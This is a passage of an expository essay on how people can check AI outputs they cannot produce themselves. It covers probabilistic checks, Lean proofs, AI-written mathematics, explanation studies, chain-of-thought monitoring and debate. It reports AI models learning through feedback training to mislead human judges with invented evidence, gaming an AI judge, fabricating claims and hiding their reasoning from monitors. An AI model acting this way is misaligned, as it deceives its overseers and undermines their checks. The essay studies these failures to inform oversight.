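Ordinary spot checks are much weaker. If only one of the 100 million entries in *C* is wrong, a checker who recomputes 20 entries at random has a 1 in 5 million chance of choosing it. Freivalds's test works because the random digits combine all the entries in each row, so an error anywhere is likely to change the answer.

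This guarantee does not depend on future cases resembling past ones, as a bound from a track record does, because the probabilities come from the checker's own coin flips. The bound holds even if the machine is new, badly designed or hostile, as long as it must commit to *C* before it has access to the results of the flips.

### Interactive and zero-knowledge proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described *interactive proofs*, a more general way to use unpredictable questions. A powerful prover tries to convince a checker with limited computing power that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the checker, but a dishonest one will almost certainly fail, whatever strategy it uses. Some interactive proofs are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning that the checker learns nothing from them except that the claim is true.

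Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised an example that uses a map. The prover claims to have coloured the map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. It swaps the three colours at random and covers every country. The checker chooses a border, and the prover uncovers the countries on either side. If their colours differ, the two repeat the procedure, starting with a new random swap.

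If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, the checker has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such a border in each round, so after 1,375 rounds a cheat has less than a one in a million chance of escaping detection. But the checker has seen only pairs of different colours chosen at random, which she could have made up herself. She is almost certain that the map has a valid colouring and does not know how to produce one.

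Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that, by asking a more powerful prover the right questions, a checker with a modest computer can verify which player can force a win in certain very large board games. As far as anyone knows, she could never work this out alone. Researchers who propose debate between AI systems have drawn on this theory of interactive proofs.

These methods work only on claims that can be stated in exact mathematical form, which rules out a claim like "this plan is good for the country." For the grid operator, a suitable claim might be that last night's plan came from the version of the software that the company had tested. A developer could in principle prove this without revealing the software, although for a large system the proof might take a great deal of computation.

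### Proofs too long to read

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that nobody could fully check by hand, and mathematicians had to decide whether to accept it. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to more than a thousand arrangements of countries, and used over a thousand hours of computer time to check them.

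The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted argument for the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Part of the four-color argument depended on a computer having worked as intended, which people can support only with the kind of evidence they have for a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by a proof, though he didn't deny that the theorem was true.

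He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius named Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he only announces his results, and his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. The grid engineer is in much the same position as Simon's colleagues if she approves a plan only because of the system's record. But mathematicians can inspect the computer's program and run it again, while Simon's colleagues have only his word.

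Another long proof shows how hard human checking can become. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of mathematics with extensive computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* recounts that twelve referees worked on it for four years and declared themselves 99 per cent sure. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* notes that they could not certify the proof as a whole. Hales then launched a project to have a computer check every step, which he and his collaborators finished in August 2014 after more than eleven years of work. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

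A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check each step against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs with a *proof assistant*, and the most popular is now Lean. Its large outer part translates convenient shorthand into elementary steps. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks those steps. Someone who doubts the result has to trust the kernel, but not the large program around it or whoever found the proof.

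A formal proof greatly reduces how much people must take on trust, and they can check the same proof with several independently written kernels, the small programs that verify each step. The empirical element that Tymoczko identified in computer-assisted proofs remains, because a kernel is software that runs on hardware and either can be faulty.

People can write a formal proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze asked others to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he had small lingering doubts about it. Johan Commelin led the team that did so. A presentation on the website of Lean, the proof assistant they used, describes the team as verifying and simplifying the argument "without fully understanding the proof" (Lean, 2026).

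The words "checked in Lean" still need some care, particularly when an AI wrote the code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses them on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He sets four questions:

- Does the formal statement say what the mathematicians mean?
- Does the code compile, so that Lean accepts it without errors?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
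- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Bugs in a proof checker matter more when the proofs come from AI than when they come from people. The proof checker Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof. A person working honestly would be unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an AI system trained to get proofs past Lean might learn to exploit one.

### The 2026 mathematics releases

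The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI system had proved that a smooth flow can break down, and published a written proof and a Lean version. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the result is that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite, in a finite time. This settles two of the institute's four versions of the problem. OpenAI says its agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it.

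Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the written proof and the Lean proof are not the same argument. They illustrate the danger with a small example in which a user gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 when *x* is 0, instead of the correct value, 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the code even though the user's proof was wrong.

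Bastounis and colleagues conclude that Lean supports the theorem and that the paper needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Buzzard estimates that around 45 per cent of the papers have at least some Lean code. However,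 theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes Buzzard's estimate that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code lack even a formal statement of the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that they had one.

Errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean version. This is only weak evidence that manuscripts with Lean code are less likely to contain errors, because the three shared a single mistake and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code.

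Human checking has been slow. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In mid-November he wrote that nobody had yet systematically applied his tests to OpenAI's Lean code. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean verification.

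In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics, which is the first half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof could not be released until a committee of five outside physicists was satisfied. They checked that the formal statement in about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They based their approval on their understanding of the problem and their trust in Lean to check the proof.

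On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it before Alpöge used it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. The volunteers ran these checkers on an inert copy of the proof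 so that hidden malicious code could not interfere.

This is far stronger evidence than Hales's referees could offer after four years. Nevertheless, the mathematician James Maynard put his confidence in the Riemann proof at 98 or 99 per cent, about the same as the referees' confidence in Hales's proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. Sutherland thinks the chance that something is wrong is about zero.

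Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians wanted a proof mainly to learn why it was true. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand his own proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release the proof in that state, while the number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." A missing explanation matters less to an engineer who only needs to know whether a plan is safe.

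In late November, more than half of OpenAI's October results still had no formal proof. No one outside the team had checked a separate Navier–Stokes paper that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released on 20 November, which claims that a fluid can break down without any outside force. The paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet published.

### When the specification is wrong

The physicists on the Yang–Mills committee could ignore the proof's million lines because they understood the statement at the top. A check can only show that a result meets its *specification*, the explicit requirements for it. Somebody still has to know whether the specification expresses what people want. For example, if a sudoku solver changes a printed digit, the finished grid may have valid rows, columns and boxes but solve a different puzzle.

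A formal statement can differ from the intended theorem in ways that are easy to miss. For Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 equals 0, because that system has no negative numbers. A mathematician who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. Lean will then check a proof of this wrong statement as strictly as any other proof.

Bastounis and colleagues document a wrongly formalised statement in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code. One lemma, an intermediate result in the written proof, limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change and so on). It uses information about *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest statement in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma. Lean accepted it because it is a valid theorem. The error does not undermine the final result, since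 Lean checked that result using the weaker statement. But a mathematician who relied on the written lemma because "the proof is checked in Lean" would be using a statement that Lean had never checked.

The mismatch can also affect the main claim. One of OpenAI's October papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. According to Buzzard, the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though he considers it an impressive achievement.

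Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, but people can still compare a particular statement with its translation. This is easiest when the statement is short and many experts already know it, as with the Riemann hypothesis. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) suggests keeping the rest of a proof faithful by splitting the written argument into segments and formalising each one.

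The specification for a grid plan is longer than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and less well tested. Suppose it requires a certain total of spare capacity, and tonight's plan meets the requirement by keeping most of it in the north-west. The plan passes every automatic check, but the lines to the south can carry only a little extra power, so if a large southern power station fails, most of the spare capacity will be useless. The people who wrote the specification wanted spare power that could reach any region in an emergency, but they required only a total. The engineer could discover this without knowing why the system chose the plan, but only if she asks whether the requirement makes sense.

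### Can people check plans for the real world?

AI researchers have argued over whether such checks could ever be enough for the most important decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, takes the most pessimistic view. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considers *pivotal* outputs, those powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI, and argues that people could not rely on checking to make any of them safe to use. His reasons are that an AI's output takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands, and that a system much more capable than its overseers would have considered possibilities that they cannot.

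Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and engineering, evaluating good work is usually much easier than producing it. He also argues that AI systems could reduce the danger by contributing many pieces of research, which people could evaluate as they arrive, so success need not depend on one decisive act.

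John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes Christiano's generalisation in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). One counter-example is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, for instance by writing a program that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Writing is easier than checking here because the writer can choose a program simple enough to understand, while the checker must assess any program she is given.

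Wentworth has also used everyday products as examples, such as portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow some of the room's air out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air from the front and give the machines good reviews. They could easily measure the loss with a thermometer and a second hose, but most don't think to try.

A good answer to the example from computation is to refuse any program that arrives without a proof that it stops, since checking the proof is routine. Lean works this way, rejecting every argument that its kernel cannot check, including some that are correct. The grid operator could likewise require each plan to come with evidence that the operator's software can verify. Suppose this rule stops every bad plan, but also 30 per cent of good ones because the system cannot supply the evidence for them. Under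 the stakes assumed earlier, the rule then adds about 0.2 units a night. If it stops only 60 per cent of the bad plans, it adds almost nothing.

Christiano's view fits much of tonight's plan. The engineer could never have drawn it up, but her software can add up the cost, confirm that supply meets the forecast demand and simulate the loss of any power line. Suppose the grid has 5,000 components that could fail, each simulation takes one second, and the company has 1,000 processors. The company can test each failure on its own in five seconds, and every pair of failures, about 12.5 million, in three and a half hours.

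Simulating every combination of three failures would take about eight months. If the planner is merely fallible, an engineer can reasonably ignore most of these combinations because they are so unlikely. But a malicious planner that knew which tests the company ran could choose a plan that would fail under an untested combination, although those three components would still have to fail. Testing a random sample of combinations would help little, because one simulation reveals little about the others. Freivalds's test exposes an error wherever the machine puts it, but nobody knows of a comparable test for power grids. Any simulator also leaves out part of the real grid.

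Wentworth's air conditioner corresponds to the stranded reserve, or to a plan that wastes money every night without breaking a rule. The engineer has the tools to find such faults but may never think to use them. Someone who does think of such a fault can rule it out in the specification, so the checks improve with experience, as long as the faults found early are not disastrous.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because one night's operating plan is not pivotal. Its effects are mostly over by morning, and engineers have a century of experience with the physics. The Riemann proof does not refute him either. People confirmed in a day an argument that no human could read, but the specification was exact and the proof did not need to be put into effect. His argument has more force if the system proposes to rebuild the national grid over twenty years. The engineer could verify the wiring and the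 budget, but whether the new grid serves the country well would depend on future weather, prices, elections and enemies, and no simulator covers them all. Christiano would presumably advise the company to build it in stages and evaluate each one. That would help only if the company could recognize a bad stage before the next one began, while it could still afford to undo it.

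## Can explanations or rival AIs make up for missing understanding?

The stranded reserve in the grid plan is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. The operator could buy software that explains each plan, or a second AI system that looks for faults in it. Either would help the engineer only if it led her to reject more bad plans without also rejecting more good ones.

### Explanations that a reader can check

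*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

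On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Even explanations written by a human expert produced no significant gain. In the veto formula, explanations lowered both *d*, the share of bad proposals rejected, and *f*, the share of good ones rejected.

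The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and so learned to rely on it less. The engineer can't spot mistakes in tonight's plan that way.

The form of the explanation also matters. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared two forms in an exploratory study of 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, or what someone's profession was. One form showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the AI's prediction. The other showed the two most similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

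The AI was right in 62.5 per cent of the cases, and people alone in about 60 per cent. With feature weights, people scored 61 per cent on incomes and 64 per cent on professions. With similar cases, they scored 71 per cent on both. If the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, participants had a specific reason to doubt it. When participants in the professions task had answered correctly on their own and then saw a wrong prediction from the AI, they kept their answer 75 per cent of the time with similar cases, but only 41 per cent with feature weights.

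The grid operator could copy this method by showing the engineer the two past nights most like tonight, along with the system's plan for each and what happened. She would not have to understand any of the plans. However, the display would show an unnoticed failure as a success.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people who answered hard factual questions with help from a fictitious language model. Participants saw the model's answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who did not give the model's answer had in effect rejected it.

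| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones only when they had sources. Without any help, they rejected right answers more often, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised *d* and lowered *f*, which is what an approver needs.

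Contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. One explanation included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations. A better language model would contradict itself less often, so its wrong answers would be harder to catch by looking for contradictions.

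The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants did not open a single link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link ended up right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not, although the first group may simply have been more careful.

The engineer can't look up the reasons for tonight's plan in a reference book, but an explanation can still include something she can check. Lumbroso proposes that a record of every consequential choice should state what would have changed the choice, in a form that a third party can test. The planning software might report that it kept the reserve in the north-west because the wind forecast there was uncertain, and that with a firm forecast it would have moved half the reserve south. The engineer could enter a firm forecast, run the planner again and see whether the reserve moves. If it doesn't,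 she knows the explanation was false without having to follow the computation. If it does, she has learned one true thing about the plan, but the plan may still be bad.

### Explanations for AI overseers

The operator might have another AI system read the explanations. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as overseers and analysed 4,551 of their judgements. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price and good service. An assistant recommended one, and the overseer read customer reviews before accepting or rejecting the recommendation. The recommendation came alone or with one of three increasingly elaborate accounts of how carefully the assistant had checked it. When the recommendation was bad, the assistant falsely claimed in the most elaborate account to have verified the requirement that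 the restaurant failed to meet.

The overseers rejected at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations on average, whatever account came with them. But as the accounts became more detailed, the overseers also rejected more correct recommendations. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, the false rejection rate rose from 39 to 60 per cent, and in one model it rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Naming the restaurant cut that 96 per cent to 65, but the rate still rose with the level of detail in three of the five models. It hardly changed in the other two, both from Anthropic.

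Suppose a detailed account raised the grid overseer's rejections by the same amounts as in the experiment, from 98.6 to 100 per cent of bad plans and from 39 to 60 per cent of good ones. With 99 good plans in 100, the extra detail would leave the company about 0.2 units a night worse off. The company would benefit only if a bad plan lost nearly 1,500 times as much as a good one gained, rather than the 50 times assumed earlier.

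The overseers did well at catching errors partly because they always had the review that exposed each error. *Beyond Accuracy* did not test hidden errors or human overseers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that models judging both images and text had the more familiar fault of accepting wrong answers because they came with plausible explanations. Telling ten such judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25 per cent, and making them answer the question first raised it by 13 per cent. The effects differed between models, so an operator would have to test its own overseer on proposals known to be good or bad.

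### Training a system to win approval

The explanations in these experiments came from systems that had not been trained on feedback from the people who read them. But developers often train language models on human approval, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards the model for producing them.

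Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. After training, people approved answers to the story questions 6 to 9 percentage points more often and programs 14 points more often, though the models' accuracy barely improved. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers after training, up from 41 per cent before.

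The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed on difficult inputs. The evaluators could earn more by judging correctly, so they had reason to be careful.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's training. The model that supplied the ratings never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each one, which in about 87 per cent of cases was not enough to answer the question. It could therefore learn only to make its answers sound right. The full account on ICLR Blogposts describes a rerun of one version of the story task with a newer model and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during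 training, and there was no sign that the model was gaining ratings by sacrificing truth.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the study's three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Their criticism means that Wen and colleagues' figures are poor estimates of what ordinary training does. But the flawed experiment resembles the grid engineer's position, because the ratings came from a judge that could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Under those conditions, training improved only the model's persuasiveness.

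More recent work supports this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that was automatically optimised against an AI judge. Its score rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because it used phrases the judge favoured, not because its work had become more precise. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing beliefs showed misaligned behaviour, such as fabricating claims, much more often. Also rewarding how the models persuaded, giving them explicit guidance and starting from a better model improved both their conduct and their persuasiveness.

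The grid operator should therefore not let the developer train the planning system on the engineer's approvals. The system might learn to produce plans that merely look sound to her when she reviews them at a quarter to six. Training on measured outcomes and simulated failures would be safer, because a plan's presentation does not affect the voltage a simulator calculates.

### Written reasoning as evidence

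Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can help the model reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that the design of these models forces them to put their reasoning into text when a task is hard, and that they have difficulty keeping information out of the text even when told to.

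Suppose a language model had drawn up tonight's grid plan and had written, somewhere in its working, that only the total reserve matters under the rules, so the cheapest choice was to keep most of it in the north-west. The engineer could learn from that sentence what the automatic checks had missed. She could not read thousands of pages of working before six o'clock, but another model could search them for her.

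The searching model can be less capable than the one it monitors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on programming tasks. This could catch cheating far more effectively than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs, and it worked even when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model.

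The method is best at catching a system that knowingly does something wrong. A planner that overlooks the stranded reserve will not mention it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, also warns that some misbehaviour escapes this kind of monitoring.

OpenAI has relied on monitoring its models' written reasoning more than on any other way of checking how their behaviour carries over to new situations. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that if developers reward a model only for its results and never for its written reasoning, training gives it no direct reason to hide bad intentions when it reasons. OpenAI concealed the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good.

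Pachocki now writes that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. First, models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these, so they cannot leave the reasoning entirely alone. Second, models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they can do more without writing anything down. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, concludes that monitoring works substantially less well for that model than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

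This decline gives an approver less reason to trust a plan when a monitor finds nothing wrong. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is bad, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm finds evidence of the fault in the reasoning behind 80 per cent of bad plans. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance that the plan is bad falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the monitor can find such evidence in a newer model's reasoning for only 20 per cent of bad plans, the chance falls only to 0.8 per cent. An admission of wrongdoing in the reasoning would still be a strong reason to reject the plan, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that the plan is good.

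It is hard to know which of these percentages applies. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals, because they think this could change with different training or larger models. Pachocki hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal activity as well as its text can restore some of what is being lost, but he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back progress in AI.

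### Debate

An overseer who cannot find the fault in a plan might still recognise it when a rival system shows it to her. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built a method on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), drawing on the theory of interactive proofs. It works as follows:

1. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question.
2. They take turns to give reasons, and each can attack any step in the other's case.
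3. The dispute narrows to smaller and smaller claims, until it reaches one that the judge can settle herself.
4. The judge names a winner, and training rewards the winning system.

In the grid case, one system might defend the plan because its total reserve is larger than the biggest power station. The other might reply that most of the reserve could not reach the south if a southern station failed, and the first might then claim that the lines have enough spare capacity. The engineer can check that claim by looking up the capacity of the lines and subtracting the power they will already be carrying. If too little capacity is left, she has a good reason to reject the plan, even though she still does not know why the planner chose it.

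Debate can examine very large arguments because the judge follows only one branch. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The argument then depends on a million basic facts. If one of them is false, a judge who checks a fact at random has a one in a million chance of finding it, but an opponent who knows where it is can lead her there in six steps.

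The scheme depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. It also assumes that the judge decides the final small question correctly and that the systems do not share a blind spot or cooperate. If neither system detects the stranded reserve, it will not come up in the debate.

### Splitting a task into parts

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described a related method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers train a new system to imitate the combined result, and that system then helps the person with harder questions. At each stage, the person judges only pieces small enough to understand.

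In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried task splitting on whole novels. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book. People could rate each step without reading the book, by comparing a summary with the text it was made from. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 per cent of the books.

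Splitting a review into parts works badly when the fault is in how the parts fit together. If the grid operator gave each region's plan to a different reviewer, the north-western reviewer would see plenty of spare capacity and the southern reviewer would see two idle stations. Each plan might be acceptable on its own. Someone would have to think to ask how power gets from one region to the other, and the person who splits the task may not understand enough to ask.

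### Obfuscated arguments

Debate was supposed to find such gaps, because an opponent could point to them. Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020): a dishonest system may be able to construct an argument so long that neither system can find the false step. The honest system can detect that the conclusion is wrong, but it cannot show the judge the mistake.

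Someone can know that a claim is false without being able to locate the error. For example, quick tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, even when nobody can find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime and divides the claim into a thousand parts, each stating that the number has no factor in a particular range. At least one part is false, but the honest debater does not know which. Here it could win by showing the judge the quick test. In other cases it may have only an impression, formed from millions of training examples, that the conclusion is wrong.

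The judge cannot reject every long argument in which a debater claims to sense a mistake, because a dishonest debater could make the same claim about a sound argument. But if she accepts every argument in which nobody can locate a mistake, she will accept false ones. This problem matters most for the work that concerns the grid engineer, because that work depends on long arguments from many small interactions, which she cannot follow.

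Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their two systems have different roles:

1. The *prover* splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. If the probabilities do not support the main claim, the prover has to challenge one of them and say whether it is too high or too low.
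4. The two systems repeat the process on that smaller claim, until the judge can decide it.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives every step a probability of 99.9 per cent. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The prover cannot defend the argument because it cannot identify a step for which 99.9 per cent is clearly too low, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding the false step.

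The same tactic could defeat an honest prover. If all 1,000 steps are true, an estimator that gives each one a probability of 99.9 per cent is off by only a tenth of a percentage point per step, which is too little for a judge to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove their result only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. The argument for a plan with several independent safeguards might be stable, because slight doubt about each safeguard would not matter much. An ordinary mathematical proof is usually not stable, since one false step invalidates it, though mathematicians can check such a proof in Lean instead. Nobody knows how many important decisions have stable arguments. The result is a theorem about idealised systems, and does not show that training would produce debaters that behave this way.

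### How weaker judges have done

In most experiments on debate, judges have answered questions about a story they have not read. Early attempts were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but passages selected from the story did. Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate each other over several rounds. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who defended the wrong answer in half the cases.

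In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AIs debate the answers to questions about stories. Without help, AI judges answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly and human judges 60 per cent. Debate raised these figures to 76 and 88 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues' training made evaluators less accurate. Khan's debaters faced an opponent who could expose a false claim, and software marked which quotations came from the story. The judges could therefore check claims against verified quotations, much as Kim's participants could check answers when they had sources.

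How much debate helps a judge depends on what the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared debate with other methods on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat questioning a single adviser on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but that comparison gave mixed results when the judge had the same information and was a weaker reasoner, for instance in mathematics. The grid engineer is closer to this second kind of judge, because she has every number in the plan but cannot work out what they mean together.

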